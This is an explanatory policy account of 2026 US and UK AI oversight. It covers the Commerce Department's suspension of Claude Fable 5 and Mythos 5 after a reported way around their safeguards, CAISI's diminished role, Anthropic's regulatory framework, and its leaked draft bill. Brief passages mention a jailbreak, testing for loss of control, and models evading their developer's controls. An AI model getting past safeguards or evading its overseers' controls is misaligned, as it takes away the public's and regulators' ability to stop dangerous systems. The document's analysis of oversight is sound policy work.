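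Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily, but Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing them for everyone. Lutnick then imposed export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users, or its customers' foreign employees, in real time, so it removed public access worldwide, including in the United States (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, dates the suspension to 12 June.

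Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities. CAISI published no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff had noticed the same weakness or how serious they thought it was.

The decision came from higher up. Lutnick signed the letter, and many officials joined the discussions, including Bessent, Cairncross and several White House aides. Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have mattered little. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Bessent and Cairncross as disagreeing over the response, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

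The Commerce Department restored access in stages. White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to find a solution with Anthropic. On 26 June Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic said it had added a safeguard that blocked the method in question, and that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate the severity of such flaws.

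Fall may have played a larger part in restoring access to the models than in removing it. He met Anthropic on the Monday after the controls took effect. Someone in government presumably had to judge whether the company's remedy was good enough, and CAISI was the obvious office to do it. Transformer, however, attributes the restored access to political pressure.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe deployment, but it objected to the procedure, which it said had to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The complaint was reasonable, because the government had a technical office whose staff had apparently tested the model, yet it published no technical finding to justify the decision. Dean Ball, the main author of the 2025 Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the approval requirements "change constantly and are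 always a secret, even to the administration itself".

Near the end of June, the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations that the White House had vetted. OpenAI had not planned any such restriction but agreed. Anthropic received a compulsory order after refusing a request, so the different treatment does not prove that officials were punishing it for its dispute with the Pentagon.

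### The August framework and British access

The June order had given officials until 1 August to finish a framework for the voluntary reviews. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed them. It expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which would make CAISI's existing work a model for the new system, but outsiders cannot check this while the document is secret.

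In September, the White House's wish to control testing also affected Britain. UK AISI had examined Claude models since 2024, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision concerned the British government.

Two weeks later Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, all launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes the senior American official cited by Politico as saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

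Anthropic appears to have complied, but the evidence is indirect. The company did not answer Kelly's request for confirmation, and the decision on Mythos 5.1 became public before anyone reported the White House's request. If the policy was as old as the official claimed, it could explain both cases. But UK AISI had contributed to Anthropic's published assessments in June and July, so either American testers had gone first then too, or the administration had not enforced the policy strictly.

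Compliance would have been much less damaging to Anthropic than withdrawing Fable 5. Delaying British testing took no product away from customers, and the company had good reason to avoid another confrontation less than three months after Lutnick's warning. But the delay meant giving up, at least temporarily, a second opinion from testers who had worked closely with Anthropic and published more than their American colleagues.

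On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its access to models before release. He said the two governments had worked closely on this and that he was "very confident" of testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he was more careful, saying that a country that relied on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

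### What CAISI tested and what the public saw

Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models, describe government testing unevenly. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, Anthropic wrote that "government organizations" were among the outside groups that had tested the model. The tests covered cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic considered the results in its risk assessment, but its description of this testing did not name the organizations.

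In June 2025, Jack Clark wanted federal testers to examine risks like loss of control. CAISI may therefore have been working on loss of control in 2026, but UK AISI also studies it, and the card's wording could refer to either organization.

UK AISI's work is easier to find than CAISI's. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes UK AISI's findings on how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, released in July, UK AISI tested the model's ability to attack simulated computer networks. Transformer found that both the June card and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI.

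This comparison counts against CAISI less than it seems to, because findings from classified tests would not appear in a system card, and a company may leave out results that the government wants to keep private. CAISI and UK AISI also have an agreement to share research and testing, so work credited to one may draw on the other. Still, in 2024 the two institutes published scores, methods and warnings for a single Claude model. By the second half of 2026, there was almost no public information about what American testers thought of new Claude models.

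### Access without much influence

Transformer argues that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI. The center lost a well-regarded director before he had properly started, then lost the right to publish most of its work, and had little say over Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The June order gave the NSA the final decision on covered models. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force that had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

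The center's testing nevertheless continued as it had since the Biden years, two people familiar with its work told Transformer. It still had some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who leads its safety work. The new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI extended its reach beyond what the institute had in 2024. The demand to test models before the British did also suggests that the White House valued American testing, although the official who defended the demand did not say that CAISI would do the testing.

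There is strong evidence that testing continued, but much weaker evidence that it affected decisions. For the year's most important decision, the evidence suggests it did not. CAISI may have helped Anthropic fix faults in its models, as it had in 2025, but too little has been published to provide equally good evidence for 2026.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the center more money and attention. Critics feared that officials would change or bury its findings to suit the AI industry. Anthropic also faced the opposite risk, that officials would use test results against it, because the White House had already quarrelled with it and the center's parent department had already taken two of its models off the market. A company that voluntarily shows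 the government its unprotected models has to trust officials to use the results fairly. In June 2026 officials had not shown the public any results.

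## Anthropic's proposals to Congress in 2026

In June 2026, the same month the administration set up its voluntary testing system and forced Claude Fable 5 offline, Anthropic published its most detailed plan for regulating companies like itself. Anthropic wanted Congress to make outside testing compulsory and give the government a way to stop unsafe models. It had argued since 2023 that measurement should come before obligations, and it now thought it was time to impose them. The plan does not mention CAISI by name.

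### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) called the plan its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial threshold would exempt small companies, as SB 53 did. Anthropic expected that dangerous models might become cheaper to train and suggested that Congress might later need a threshold based on what a model can do.

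These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In June 2025, Jack Clark had asked federal testers to examine something similar to loss of control. Anthropic left that request out of its next statements, but the framework would make testing for loss of control a legal duty for developers.

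Each developer would publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had complied. It would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering its public models and any substantially riskier ones it used only internally. It would also report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them. Fines for skipping these duties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

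Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would also have to start using at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the full risk report, examine the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic recognized that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so it suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. It also raised the possibility of licensing evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

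Anthropic was less certain about how the government should block a model, and offered a range of options. In the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

- The company had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

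The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic listed several protections against abuse that lawmakers could combine. They could require the agency to go to court, perhaps with emergency orders that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. They could require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, a rule with obvious appeal to Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon for retaliation. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. In that case, a government tester who found a dangerous ability could not trigger a block unless the company or its evaluator also reported the danger.

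### The unnamed agency

The framework gives these powers to an "Agency" that Anthropic did not identify, perhaps partly so that other countries could adapt the plan. It comes closest to mentioning CAISI in a second part, on society's defenses against biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic wanted "the national AI safety institute or equivalent body" to develop cyber tests with the intelligence agencies and national laboratories, and to issue guidance as models crossed dangerous thresholds. Trump's June order had given the lead on similar work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

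Anthropic also wrote that a government agency should ideally be able to do everything the company wanted from private evaluators, including judging a model's overall risk, and could "eventually supplement or even substitute for" them. That would be a much bigger job than the office has ever had. In 2024 the institute warned readers not to treat its results as a verdict on whether Claude was safe to release. The framework's evaluators would have to give an opinion on much the same question.

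In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published with the framework, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. He wrote that either a government agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government could do the testing, but he did not choose between them. The essay's section on regulation does not mention CAISI or NIST.

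Amodei wrote that Anthropic changed its position because the evidence had changed. In 2023 and 2024, he said, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could have imposed useless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore settled on transparency rules. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities then convinced him that the risks had arrived. Anthropic did express such doubts at the time, but Amodei's account does not fully match the record, because the company had urged the government to mandate external testing as early as June 2023.

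In August 2026, Anthropic's *Policy* page still mentioned the company's advocacy for "well-funded teams" inside NIST. It noted that Anthropic already submitted its systems to CAISI and UK AISI, and it called for sustained investment in evaluators. It did not repeat Clark's September 2025 request that Congress authorize CAISI permanently.

### The bill to codify CAISI

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to codify the office. The bill came from Jay Obernolte, who had also led the House bill that lapsed in 2024. The new bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032.

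Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, Roll Call reported. NIST had received the same amount in fiscal 2024 to establish the institute, before the institute had tested any Claude model. Obernolte called his bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right figures. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more money for the center but did not want the question to delay the bill.

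These sums help explain why Anthropic's framework relied on private evaluators first. An office with $10 million a year could not examine every frontier developer's models, safeguards and risk reports twice a year. Authorizing $100 million would not have guaranteed that the center received any of it.

Obernolte was also working on a much broader bill. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities had motivated her to support it, so Anthropic's technology may have helped the bill as much as its lobbying did. The draft would codify CAISI, set safety rules for frontier developers, and override, or preempt, some state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year preemption clause,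 aimed at state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and a voluntary federal program for testing models.

Neither the Great American AI Act, a House draft, nor Anthropic's framework would require developers to give CAISI access to their models. The Act would write CAISI into law but let companies decline the federal testing program. Anthropic's framework would make testing mandatory for companies, without guaranteeing the government's own testers a role in it.

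On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this was seven weeks after the draft's release, which is very fast for Congress. In October the FRONTIER Act was still the main AI safety bill before Congress.

Anthropic had endorsed Obernolte's 2024 bill by name. In August 2026, its policy page listed state laws it had supported, but not the bill to codify CAISI or the Great American AI Act. This is weak evidence that Anthropic was reluctant to support them, because the list covered transparency laws. But by September, Anthropic was offering Congress its own text. When the committee approved the CAISI bill, Obernolte still expected to revise its funding before a full House vote. Any bill that does not pass both chambers by early January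 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bills did.

### The confidential draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The 37-page document was last edited on 29 September. Rijo noted in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) that the findings section was empty and that the penalties and an appropriation figure were still blank or in brackets.

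The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator. Independent evaluators would register with the department and assess frontier models every 180 days. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), no other agency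 or official could suspend it under the bill.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, went through the clauses on evaluators and courts. Together these accounts show how far the draft had moved from the framework:

| Subject | June framework | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Unnamed agency | Commerce Department |
| Quality of evaluators | Government standards, with licensing, ratings and random assignment as options | Registration; evaluators certify themselves |
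| Payment of evaluators | Public or pooled funding suggested | Developer may pay |
| Risk that justifies blocking | "Significant" risk of catastrophic harm | "Imminent" risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Who can block | Agency or court, depending on the option chosen | Federal court only |
| State laws | Preempt only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Preempt state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

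The spokesperson's description was therefore only partly accurate. The draft kept the framework's general design, but its provisions on nearly every question Anthropic had left open in June were lenient toward developers.

Anthropic took the casualty and damage figures, which drew much of the press coverage, from California law, and the June framework had already recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The word "imminent" matters more, because a model could give thousands of people real help with biological weapons without anyone being able to show that an attack was close. SB 53 uses its definition mainly to decide which risks a company must assess and disclose. Using similar numbers to decide when a court may stop a model is riskier, because by the time officials can prove that 50 people are about to die, it may be too late to help them.

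Commerce, which would decide whether to go to court, is CAISI's parent department, so CAISI's staff would be well placed to advise it. Commerce had also taken Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. Some developers might share less with CAISI if Commerce could use CAISI's findings in a lawsuit.

### The backlash

Safety advocates had expected Anthropic to push for something stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim found the draft much weaker than the act. Both require outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them, and it also makes a dangerous model easier to block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators without such standards would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic itself had warned of this danger in June and suggested remedies that the draft left out.

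Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research. Both bills would override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

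The draft would not have let Commerce later set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and Amodei was complaining at the time that Congress moved far too slowly for AI. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to defend. In June, Anthropic had wanted an agency to review at least the coverage criteria every year, and had thought agency rules could help keep the system current.

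Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but objected to a company writing the first draft of its own liability test. Companies that face regulation tend to propose standards they can meet. This objection is weak on its own, since lobbyists often supply bill text and lawmakers can ignore it, but it is stronger here because Anthropic had published one position and then circulated a weaker one in a document marked confidential.

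### Anthropic's reply and the case for a judge

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply at length. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework could look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. The text did not include everything the company wanted from Congress.

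He conceded most on preemption, saying Anthropic would revise the wording to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds. But he said Anthropic also had to consider the concerns of some members of Congress, who were very reluctant to pass an AI law that put no limits on federal or state regulation.

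Cimino conceded less on blocking. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can over urgent workplace dangers, but with protection against abuse of a "substantial" power. Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse. In June, Lutnick had removed its models without publishing a technical finding, and in August a federal judge had called one of the Pentagon's designations unlawful retaliation. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also cited the June removal as an example of the uncertainty governments and developers face without a clear statute.

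Mowshowitz agreed that a formal procedure would be better than what happened to Fable 5, and he took the danger of political abuse seriously. But he argued that because the technology might cause irreversible harm, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He added that the workplace safety law allows a court to issue a temporary order without notice to the employer, which is closer to his position than to the draft's.

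Anthropic's June framework had already proposed a reasonable compromise, in which an emergency order could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A judge would then review a politically motivated order fairly quickly, and a dangerous model would not remain available in the meantime.

Other parts of the draft are difficult to justify as protection against abuse, because they would also protect a developer from an honest regulator. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

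The draft also probably would not have prevented another case like Fable 5. Although Stanciuc reported that only the court could suspend a model, Cimino said that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he was right, Lutnick could still have removed Fable 5 in the same way, because the draft's tight limits would have applied only to the new power to block models, not to the existing one that officials had used against Anthropic.

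Whatever standard the court applied, Commerce would need technical evidence to meet it. Mowshowitz worried that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He overlooked CAISI, which already tests unreleased models, but CAISI's access depends on voluntary agreements. A government that wanted to use a blocking power would therefore have strong reason to give CAISI secure funding and a right of access. The FAA comparison in Amodei's essay supports the same conclusion.

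### Amodei's account and the lobbying campaign

Amodei gave his own explanation on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document. The preemption language was too broad. He had not read the text himself, and said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

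This matches Cimino's account of the requests from Congress, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's first response. In October the spokesperson had called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By December Amodei described it as less than a formal bill and partly a mistake. It is plausible that he had not read the 37-page legal draft, but his staff had shown it to lawmakers as Anthropic's idea of a federal law, in a year when he had made such a law one of his main public causes.

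Anthropic also planned to spend heavily on persuading Congress. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the framework and a companion proposal on job losses, without giving a sum. In December, just after making another public appeal for federal rules on all frontier developers, he said he would personally join the lobbying in Washington and the states over the coming months. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, said Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".
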